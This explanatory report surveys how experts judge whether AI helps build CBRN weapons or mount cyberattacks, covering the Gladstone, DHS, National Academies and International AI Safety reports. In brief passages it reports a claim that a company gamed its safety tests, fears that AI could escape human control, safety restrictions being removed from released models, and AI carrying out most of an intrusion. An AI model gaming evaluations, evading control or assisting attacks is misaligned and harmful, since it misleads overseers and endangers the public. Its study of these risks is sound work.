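# Expert assessments of whether AI could help develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons

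## What the experts are asked, and why their judgement is needed

Governments, AI companies and researchers have spent several years asking whether artificial intelligence could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out destructive cyberattacks. Catastrophic attacks are rare and much of the evidence about them is secret, so the answer comes largely from experts: virologists, weapons specialists, intelligence analysts, computer-security practitioners, AI researchers and forecasters with good track records. They give their views in interviews, committee reports, hearings, surveys and forecasting exercises.

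Experts who seem to disagree about AI and weapons are often answering different questions, so the wording matters a good deal. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found a similar difference when they compared the safety frameworks in which leading AI companies list the capabilities that should trigger extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks was based on how much additional harm to expect, while OpenAI's was based on what the model could do. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

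### Four claims in one sentence

"AI could help people develop weapons" can mean that a model gives accurate information, that a person who uses it succeeds more often at some task, that an attack becomes more likely, or that the expected harm to society goes up. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a chatbot correctly explains how to pick a common door lock. This may bring no uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task with AI, compared with the same person using other available tools. Free videos may explain the method just as well, or the learner may lack dexterity rather than information. Even if the chatbot coaches so well that twice as many beginners open the lock, burglary need not become more common if most of them are hobbyists and the town's burglars already get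 in through open windows. And if burglaries do rise, the town's total losses can still fall if burglars switch from houses to garden sheds, which are now quick to open but hold less of value.

Anterola and colleagues write the last claim as a formula. For each route to an attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose the town sees 1,000 attempted burglaries a year, one in five succeeds, and the average loss is $2,000. Expected harm is $400,000 a year. With the chatbot, there are 1,200 attempts, one in four succeeds, and the average loss drops to $1,300. Successful burglaries rise from 200 to 300, but expected harm falls to $390,000. AI's contribution is the difference between the two totals, summed over every route. With weapons that can kill very many people, the harm per success is so large that even a small rise in the number of attempts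 or the success rate can outweigh everything else in the sum.

Benchmarks, which score AI models on a fixed set of test tasks, mostly measure the quality of the information the models provide. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that models with strong benchmark scores did not significantly raise novices' success in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), however, novices gained a great deal on tasks done at a computer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", meaning practical competence at the bench. It adds that uplift has no clear meaning until someone specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what equipment they have.

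The link between uplift and attack is just as weak. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a fivefold rise in novices' laboratory success, and the typical forecast likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak only about doubled. However, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports the common view that people rarely attempt epidemic terrorism partly because it is so difficult. If that is right, more people may also try once a tool makes the work easier.

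### Stages, actors and tools

The broad stages of a weapons effort are planning, design, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, and delivery to the target. Cyberattacks go through similar stages, with entry into a network instead of physical delivery. If every stage must succeed, the probability of overall success is the product of each stage's probability of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

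An attempt succeeds only if every stage does, so five stages with a 50% chance each give it about a 3% chance overall. AI that makes one stage certain doubles the figure to about 6%, while AI that raises every stage to 80% brings it to about 33%. Two experts can therefore agree on how well an AI model performs at one stage but disagree about the danger, because they judge the other stages differently. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, think gains at different stages are likely to arrive together, since a model that is good at one task tends to be good at related ones. Most current risk models assume these gains are independent.

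The weak stage also differs by weapon. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can restrain nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but biological agents occur in nature and can multiply, so skill is one of the main remaining barriers to biological weapons.

The skills and resources of whoever is trying to make a weapon matter as much as the type of weapon. The least capable is a lone novice with little training and a home set-up. A trained individual has a relevant doctorate and perhaps access to a university facility; Righetti's examples include Bruce Ivins, whom investigators suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001. An organised group can divide the work among specialists and pay for premises. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. States can spend far more, and Righetti cites an estimate of $35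 billion for the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Novices have the most to gain from AI because they can do the least without it, which is one reason Righetti studied individuals and very small groups. We can learn little about states from an assessment of novices, because a state already employs the people whose advice a chatbot imitates. A state might still gain speed or a new idea from AI, and a modest improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to a hopeless one.

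"AI" also covers more than one kind of system. General language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, learn largely from text and can discuss almost any subject. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genetic sequences, and propose new ones. Righetti, following a 2023 paper by Jonas Sandbrink, distinguishes between spreading known skills to more people and extending what the most skilled people can do. Experts have tended to associate language models with the first effect and design tools with the second.

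That division is weakening. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested language models that operate protein-design software for the user, and its results suggest that they reduce the expertise needed for significant parts of the work. An expert who once judged design tools useless to novices was assuming that the novice had to run the software alone. The number of specialised tools is also growing, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for stronger defences, stressing that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses.

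### Why ask experts at all

Insurers can estimate flood risk from records of past floods, but there are hardly any comparable records for AI-assisted weapons. Bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, and Righetti had to borrow comparisons from other fields for events with no precedent. There is far more data on cybercrime, enough for Anterola and colleagues to build an illustrative estimate of expected harm, though they chose many of its inputs themselves. When they applied the same method to biology, they found the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate. Even good incident records rarely show whether the attacker used AI or what difference it made.

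Some of the missing evidence is classified, especially evidence about states. Other evidence is an information hazard, meaning that it is true but dangerous to spread. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help a reader develop one. Researchers who directly test whether a model can help with weapons may also breach security laws or arms-control treaties, so they usually test it on harmless tasks instead. Someone must then judge how far the results apply to weapons.

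Another difficulty is that laboratory studies can take months to plan and run. By the time Romero-Severson and colleagues published their pilot on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2025, the company had superseded that model. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) saw a growing gap between what anyone can demonstrate about models and what the newest systems do in practice.

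Officials cannot wait for these questions to be settled, a problem other fields have also faced. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements, often as probabilities. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. The nuclear power industry uses it, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites this as a precedent for AI.

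Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to calibrate on. They see the growing reliance on expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for poor tests of AI systems. A probability from an expert panel summarises what its members know and believe, but it adds no new measurements.

### Which experts

A domain expert has training or work experience in the subject asked about, such as virology or cybersecurity. Questions about weapons, however, span several professions.

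| Expertise | What it helps to judge | What it often leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | How past programmes worked and why they failed | What current AI systems can do |
| Laboratory or technical practice | How hard a task is to learn and perform | Who would misuse the skill |
| Intelligence and policing | Who has the intent and money, and how plots come to light | Whether a technical plan would work |
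| AI | What models can do now and may do soon | Obstacles away from the computer |
| Forecasting | How to turn scattered evidence into a probability | Technical detail |

No one person has all the expertise listed in the table. Each row takes years to learn, and secrecy makes some rows hard to combine. For example, a university virologist will normally not see intelligence files, and an analyst who does see them may never have worked in a laboratory. People who know both a weapons-related field and AI are rare, according to the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on, and its participants thought that meaningful estimates required knowledge of both. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), this shortage led the researchers to consult human experts on AI's effect for only one of their attack models and use language models to simulate the panel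 for the others.

Many studies also ask superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They may be better than specialists at remembering how rarely dramatic events occur. It is unclear whether they can judge highly technical questions, such as how much a given AI skill helps at one step of a cyberattack.

### How organisers collect and report the answers

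The simplest method is the interview, in which a report's writers question specialists and summarise their answers. A committee studies the evidence together and publishes conclusions that its members can all support. In testimony and open letters, people put their own views on record, often to press for a decision. In a survey, many people answer the same questions. They are often a convenience sample, meaning people the organisers could reach rather than a random draw from a defined population. The Delphi method is a survey in several rounds, in which anonymous experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it with 272 experts. In forecasting exercises, participants estimate the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a stated date. Risk models divide the path to harm into steps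 and calculate the result from an estimate for each step.

Combining experts' answers generally improves them. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found in a case study on natural resource management that pooled judgements from diverse people were almost always better than those of individuals (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*). Few catastrophic attacks have happened, so it is hard to test whether the same is true of judgements about them.

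How the organisers combine the experts' answers can change the reported estimate. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a certain kind of attack will kill at least 100,000 people next year. That number of deaths is the harm threshold, the minimum loss for an event to count. They answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median (the middle answer) is 0.3%, while the mean (the sum divided by five) is 2.3%, mostly because one expert answered 10%.

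These answers give the baseline risk, which is the probability of the harm before the assumed change in AI capability. The organisers then ask for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of the harm if a stated event happens. The event might be the release of a model that lets one in ten novices complete a task that almost none can complete today. The answers become 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.9%, 3% and 20%. The median has tripled to 0.9% and the mean has roughly doubled to 4.9%, and a newspaper could accurately report either figure.

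Neither figure is a forecast that the risk will rise, because nobody has yet said how likely such a model is to appear. If the chance is one in five, the medians imply an overall risk of 0.42% (0.2 × 0.9% + 0.8 × 0.3%).

Expected harm is also a mean, taken over possible outcomes instead of over people. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths is 1,000 expected deaths a year, even though nobody dies in nearly every year. Because rare catastrophes can account for so much of expected harm, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked for such a probability, for human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths.

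## Interviews and consultations for US government reports

In 2024 the US government received two reports on AI and weapons of mass destruction that drew heavily on conversations with experts. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, wrote one for the State Department, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote the other for President Biden. The best public models then were from the same generation as OpenAI's GPT-4, so the experts' views of AI's abilities are now out of date. How the two teams gathered those views still matters, because readers can easily take a phrase like "more than 200 experts" to mean a survey.

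### Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone, began briefing US officials on AI in 2021, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles CBRN dangers. In October 2022, after further briefings, the bureau invited bids for a report that would help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, so the company that had alerted the bureau to the danger also assessed it. Gladstone also runs AI briefings for government employees, and its report recommended that the government spend heavily on educating officials about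 AI.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) report in *Defense in Depth* that they worked for thirteen months and spoke with more than 200 people. These people came from the US, British and Canadian governments, large cloud providers, AI safety organisations, the security and computing professions, and the leading AI companies, where the authors had "formal and informal contacts". The executive summary does not give the number of people from each group, a rule for choosing them or a common list of questions.

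Jeremie Harris explained in GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction* how interviewees were selected. He and his co-authors already knew who the field's main contributors were and had spoken to many of them. They then tried to reach every important group with informed views, including sceptics of AI risk. At the AI companies, they spoke to executives and to policy, safety and research staff. They also held workshops where weapons specialists from across the US government criticised their analysis and recommendations. This was a useful check because few AI researchers know much about weapons, but the executive summary does not record what the specialists disputed.

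#### What the authors claimed about weapons

Harris and colleagues worried that people would turn AI into a weapon and that AI systems would escape human control. On weaponization, they wrote that advanced systems might "design and even execute catastrophic biological, chemical, or cyber attacks". Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, gives their example of a user who brings down the North American power grid with a single typed command. They were more tentative about biology. Krietzberg (2024), who had read the full report, wrote in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* that the biological claim was about future models that might help someone create a weapon.

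The report also described two ways dangerous models could reach attackers. A foreign government or criminal group might steal a model from a US company with weak security. Or a company might publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and users could then cheaply remove its safety restrictions. Edouard Harris told TIME that nobody can reverse such a release.

All of these claims concern what a model or its user could do. Estimating expected harm would also require knowing how many people would try and how often they would succeed, which the claims do not cover. The supporting evidence in the executive summary is also thin. For its opening statement that AI is creating new risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, Harris and colleagues cite their own earlier survey of AI technologies, a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power, a tweet about malware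 by Jack Clark, and Senate testimony by Dario Amodei. None of these four sources is a trial comparing people who have AI with people who do not. Clark and Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude.

#### How the authors used anonymous remarks

TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* explains that the report included excerpts from private conversations with company employees, without naming them or their employers. One employee said their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their company had too few measures to contain a highly capable system. Technical staff at several companies judged that a sophisticated attacker could steal their models. A person with "direct knowledge" of one company's practices said it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass them.

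Anonymity let people speak who feared losing influence inside their companies, but readers cannot tell whether the complaints came from four companies or mostly from one, or whether each speaker had seen the problem or only heard about it. The remarks about theft and testing are relevant to weapons risks because they suggest ways a company's safeguards could fail. They are weaker evidence about how much a model without safeguards would help an attacker, which is a question for weapons specialists and experiments.

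The people who came forward were probably more worried than their colleagues. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies were on a safe course. Researchers without such doubts had less reason to contact it. When the report came out, his brother wrote that the team had begun with concerns but "no preconceptions", and had looked for reasons to change its mind. That is a fair answer to the charge that the team had decided in advance, but the people it heard from may still have been unrepresentative.

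#### The private probabilities

The only numerical estimates of catastrophe that the press repeated from the report came from a very small poll. In December 2023 the authors asked "a handful" of researchers at leading AI companies how likely an AI catastrophe was in 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan notes that the authors called the estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias. Krietzberg reports that Edouard Harris later said only "5-10" people had answered and that the 20% was something of an outlier. Harris added that people who worked on the most advanced systems had given the higher numbers in every case.

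It is not clear what the probabilities refer to. According to the report, the question was about an AI incident leading to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. According to Edouard Harris's announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, the question was whether "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during that year. Someone who expected a fatal mistake in 2024 and the resulting disaster in 2030 could give a low probability in answer to the first question and a high one in answer to the second.

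The size of the catastrophe was just as vague. The executive summary defines catastrophic risks as running "up to and including" human extinction, but sets no minimum. In *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz (2024) considered 4% to 20% crazily high for extinction within a single year. If catastrophe meant at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, however, his own estimate would have been near the low end of that range. The question also covered every kind of AI catastrophe, so the estimates don't show how much of the risk came from weapons.

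The lowest and highest answers in a poll don't show how the other answers were distributed. If five people answered 4%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 20%, the median would be 5%. If they answered 4%, 17%, 18%, 19% and 20%, the range would be the same but the median would be 18%. Harris's remark about the outlier suggests that the real answers looked more like the first set.

The absence of a global AI catastrophe by the end of 2024 hardly tests the estimates. An event with a 20% chance of happening fails to occur four times out of five, and there is no agreed way to check whether humanity got onto a "path".

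People still often give personal probabilities of this kind, and the figures still vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 10% to 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

#### Criticism and replies

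The first page of *Defense in Depth* carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN. The government paid for the report, so headlines calling it "government-commissioned" were accurate, but it did not adopt the report's views.

Much of the criticism was about the proposed remedies, which included a new federal agency to license advanced AI and a law against training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt such a limit. He also wondered whether a ban on publishing large models would simply send open-source developers to Europe.

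Other critics thought the evidence was weak, mainly on loss of control. Krietzberg complained that the authors said there was evidence for their fears about superhuman AI but did not explore it. The authors conceded that there was no direct empirical evidence that such a future system would behave dangerously or that it would behave safely. They also acknowledged that AI companies may have reasons to exaggerate what their systems will soon do. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also real threats.

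Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the report, but he thought it would only inform newcomers and not persuade an informed sceptic, since it largely stated conclusions that its supporters already held. He found the section on weapons less controversial than the one on loss of control, because most people accept that AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, even if they disagree about how much.

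Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that the numerical limits on computing power were only examples, meant to show how a regulator might calculate its own. Mowshowitz answered that he had not realised this, and that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. The executive summary says that some of the recommendations may be flawed and need checking by specialists.

Harris later commented that the authors had met strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the words "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks). He did not say who had objected. The third author, Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, had left Gladstone by then. On the day the report appeared, he launched a political fundraising group to campaign for AI safety laws. Readers had reason to treat the report partly as advocacy, though this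 does not make its claims false.

### The Department of Homeland Security's report to the President

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required several expert assessments of AI and set deadlines for them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and how AI might help to counter them. DHS also had to tell the President which types of model might present such risks and recommend ways to oversee them. The order required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It also required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of certain safety tests with the government.

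The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office handled the work within DHS. CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) lists the contributors as AI and CBRN experts from DHS, the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academia and outside organisations that evaluate models. The order had named nearly the same groups, so the White House had largely decided which kinds of experts DHS would consult before the work began.

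It made sense to consult the Department of Energy, AI companies and outside evaluators. The department oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories and employs people with access to secret information about weapons. AI companies know their own models, and outside evaluators have less reason to protect a company's reputation. But a list of groups does not show how many people came from each, whether they answered the same questions or whose opinion prevailed when they disagreed.

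#### What DHS concluded

DHS concentrated on chemical and biological threats; a later section deals with radiological and nuclear ones. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the department's central judgement, which was that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks" by improving attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". The judgement includes no estimate of how much more able attackers would become or how many attacks would follow.

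An attacker with good instructions still needs somewhere to work, and Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that DHS still saw access to facilities as a hurdle. However, DHS thought that cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, could allow someone to develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. If so, these laboratories might reduce an obstacle that a chatbot cannot remove.

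ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* reports that DHS also linked the risk from AI to existing limitations in US biological and chemical security regulations and their enforcement. The same model could therefore be more dangerous in a country with loose controls on materials and laboratories than in one with strict controls. Tightening these controls may be among the most useful responses, even though it has little to do with AI.

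DHS had written that AI "may" create new risks, but some media coverage expressed more certainty. *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, an ABC News article (Barr, 2024), says the technology "will" make attacks easier to plan and carry out. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the department's WMD office, was also firmer in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, saying that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors". She also wanted to protect the benefits of AI for chemistry and biology, and described the aim as balancing containing risk with encouraging innovation.

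#### Where the experts lacked common ground

DHS acknowledged that AI developers had no shared way of measuring the danger. According to Digital Policy Alert, developers had set up internal evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, but their approaches varied. Two companies could give officials different risk assessments of similar models partly because one used harder questions or counted different answers as dangerous.

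DHS also noted that the science is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves peaceful and harmful purposes. A model's explanation of how a toxin affects the body may help a doctor as much as a poisoner. Experts can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it is a cause for concern.

#### Publication and recommendations

The report reached the White House in late April 2024. DHS released excerpts on 29 April and the report itself in June. The recommendations built on voluntary promises that AI companies had already made to the White House, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. They included new guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data and protection from prosecution for certain disclosures to the government. The recommendations were much milder than Gladstone's proposal to license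 AI development and punish some releases with prison, although both reports warned of catastrophic weapons.

### What consultation can and cannot establish

Consultation is a good way to find out which mechanisms informed people worry about. Gladstone's interviewees described how someone could steal a model and how a company could game its own tests. The DHS report drew attention to cloud laboratories and weak regulations. One informed person can be enough to identify a problem, because others can then check whether it exists, even if nobody else had noticed it.

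The same strength makes interviews a poor way to count opinions. If a share *p* of all experts hold some concern, and an interviewer speaks to *n* of them at random, the chance of hearing the concern at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In 200 interviews with randomly chosen experts, a concern held by only 1% of experts has an 87% chance of coming up at least once, and one held by half of them is practically certain to. Readers therefore cannot tell from a quote by one worried engineer whether a concern is rare or common. Gladstone was even more likely to hear rare fears, because it did not choose its interviewees at random and became a meeting point for worried researchers.

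Unstructured interviews make it even harder to count how many experts hold a view, because the questions change from one interview to the next. An interviewer who hears about poor security at one company will sensibly ask about it at the next. If thirty people then mention security, some of them may have done so only because the interviewer raised it. Without a record of who was asked which question, readers also can't treat silence as disagreement.

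Surveys can avoid some of these problems. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of a large survey of AI researchers put most questions to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. Those who answered a question were therefore an unbiased sample of the participants, though not necessarily of the whole profession. A 2026 survey of security practitioners, described in a later section, also used set questions. Gladstone could have done something similar by ending each of its 200 conversations with the same two or three precisely worded questions and publishing all the answers. Its respondents would still have been a convenience sample, but readers could have seen how opinion differed between, say, weapons specialists and AI company staff.

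Consultation is even weaker as a guide to how likely the harm is. So few people know both AI and weapons that someone has to combine different specialists' knowledge in an explicit estimate. Otherwise, a general impression of alarm or calm takes the place of an estimate.

The reports by Gladstone AI and DHS are also not independent confirmations of each other. Both teams consulted people from AI companies. In a Gladstone press release, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at DHS, credits the company with bringing the department's leaders "up to speed on advanced AI" and says this began well before ChatGPT. DHS had its own weapons experts and may well have reached its conclusions without Gladstone, but the agreement between the reports counts for less because Gladstone had briefed the department's leaders.

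### What became of the order and the recommendations

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required the DHS report. The report remained public. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new AI Action Plan.

The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, put much more emphasis on speed and deregulation, and proposed withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules. It still called on the government to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including chemical and biological ones. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the plan's national security provisions but warned that they would remain aspirational without money, staff and clear deadlines, at a time of deep cuts across the government.

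Gladstone's main proposals have not become law either. The report was supposed to inform the bureau's decision on whether to add AI to its list of monitored risks, but the State Department did not answer when TIME asked whether the bureau had done so. Gladstone went on to write a policy guide for Congress. By the summer of 2026 the idea of strong federal powers had returned. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions bipartisan legislation that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major bills and drafts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, much as Gladstone had wanted. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

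## Expert committees and intelligence assessments

When a report is based on interviews, its writers decide what the experts collectively think. Committee members must agree on this themselves because they all sign one text. Intelligence agencies also publish a single agreed judgement, usually without naming their analysts or sources. Committee reports and intelligence assessments therefore give readers one answer instead of a range, and it is hard to tell how much the contributors agreed.

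### The National Academies on biological design tools

The executive order behind the DHS report also led to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which the Defense Department sponsored.

The Academies appointed a committee of twelve experts in AI, infectious agents or biosecurity. Its co-chairs came from the University of Michigan and the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. Other members worked at Microsoft, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and a research facility at Fort Detrick, the US Army's centre for biodefence. The members did not speak for their employers. Some worked for organisations that build or use the tools being assessed, which gave them first-hand knowledge but also a professional interest in the committee's conclusions.

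The committee read the scientific literature and held three public meetings between August and October 2024, each with outside speakers. The speakers included John Jumper and David Baker, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on proteins, and Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. Members saw no classified information. They studied what the tools could do and stressed that they were not assessing threats, so they did not consider who might want to misuse the tools.

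Nine outside reviewers then read a draft. The National Academies published their names but kept their comments confidential, did not ask them to endorse the conclusions and did not show them the final version. Readers therefore can't tell what the reviewers objected to or whether the committee changed the report in response. The summary records no votes or minority statement. A week after publication, one member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed. That fits the committee's moderate tone, but it doesn't show whether the other eleven members began with the same view.

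#### What the committee found

The committee studied specialised biological tools, a narrower subject than the title of its report suggests. It considered general chatbots only as possible future assistants for operating those tools, so its findings have little bearing on whether a chatbot can coach a novice.

The National Academies assessed how much the tools add to what people could already do, for three tasks of increasing difficulty:

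- Toxins and other simple molecules. Existing tools could design these, but the harm would probably stay local and not reach the scale of an epidemic.
- More dangerous versions of existing pathogens. Tools might model some specific features related to virulence, but poor data and the complexity of the biology held them back.
- A new virus designed from scratch. No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

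The committee also judged that the tools did not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical organism, though automated laboratories might do so later. It gave no probabilities or confidence ratings for these findings.

Much of the committee's reasoning concerned the data available to train AI models. AlphaFold, the best-known protein model, learned from about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment. No comparable dataset linked the genes of viruses to how they spread or cause disease. The committee therefore recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute watch for new datasets as an early warning. Under what it called an "if-then" strategy, officials would look for a particular capability once someone had assembled the relevant dataset, and assess the risk if that capability appeared. One of the strategy's triggers was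 an AI model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus that can copy itself.

#### The AI-designed viruses

The committee held its last public meeting in October 2024, and *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced its report the following March. By the end of 2025, researchers had used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first time generative AI had designed a whole genome, and notes that the virus infects bacteria, not people. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had designed a synthetic virus with generative AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) calls that the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature, although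 the 2025 virus seems to be an earlier candidate.

The finding that no tool could design a virus is therefore out of date. A narrower version may still hold, because designing a virus that infects bacteria does not show that anyone can design a human pathogen capable of causing an epidemic. The finding on existing pathogens is also dated, since Bengio and colleagues report that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than the natural ones. But they note that AI-generated designs often fail in the laboratory. The committee's point about physical production is less dated.

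It is less clear whether these viruses meet the committee's own trigger. The 2025 virus was arguably new, but the designs often fail, so "predictably" is hard to justify. The committee also did not say whether a virus that infects bacteria should count. Officials could argue about the wording for months. Guerra wants layered defences in place before the capability becomes undeniable, which would mean acting when the trigger is only partly met. The committee prescribed only a risk assessment in response, so acting early would take little effort.

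### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for a regular scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks. Its second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chaired that edition and led a writing team of more than 30 people.

Subject specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior academic advisers, civil society groups, AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating bodies includes China, India, the EU and the UK, but not the United States.

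The writers had "full discretion" over the content and took up reviewers' comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer had a veto. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. Over 100 experts did contribute, but they did not necessarily agree with every sentence. It is safer to treat the text as the writing team's synthesis after an unusually wide review.

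Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hold novices back, while others think AI already makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. They also describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. They don't say how many experts take each side.

#### Biological and chemical weapons

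Bengio and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI can provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that models can supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing.

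They are much less sure what this means for actual attacks, where "substantial uncertainty" remains. An Anthropic study found that models without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small, tested older models and may have recruited unrepresentative people. The writers wanted larger studies to confirm the newer result. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which found no significant gain for novices, appeared the same month.

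A survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, researchers judged 23% of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. There is less evidence on chemical weapons because researchers have evaluated chemical risks less than biological ones.

This is more consistent with the National Academies' findings than it appears, because a chatbot can be excellent at troubleshooting laboratory work while design tools remain poor at inventing human pathogens. The difference between chatbots and design tools may matter less in future, since Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now operate specialised tools on a user's behalf.

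#### Cyberattacks

The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues find "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

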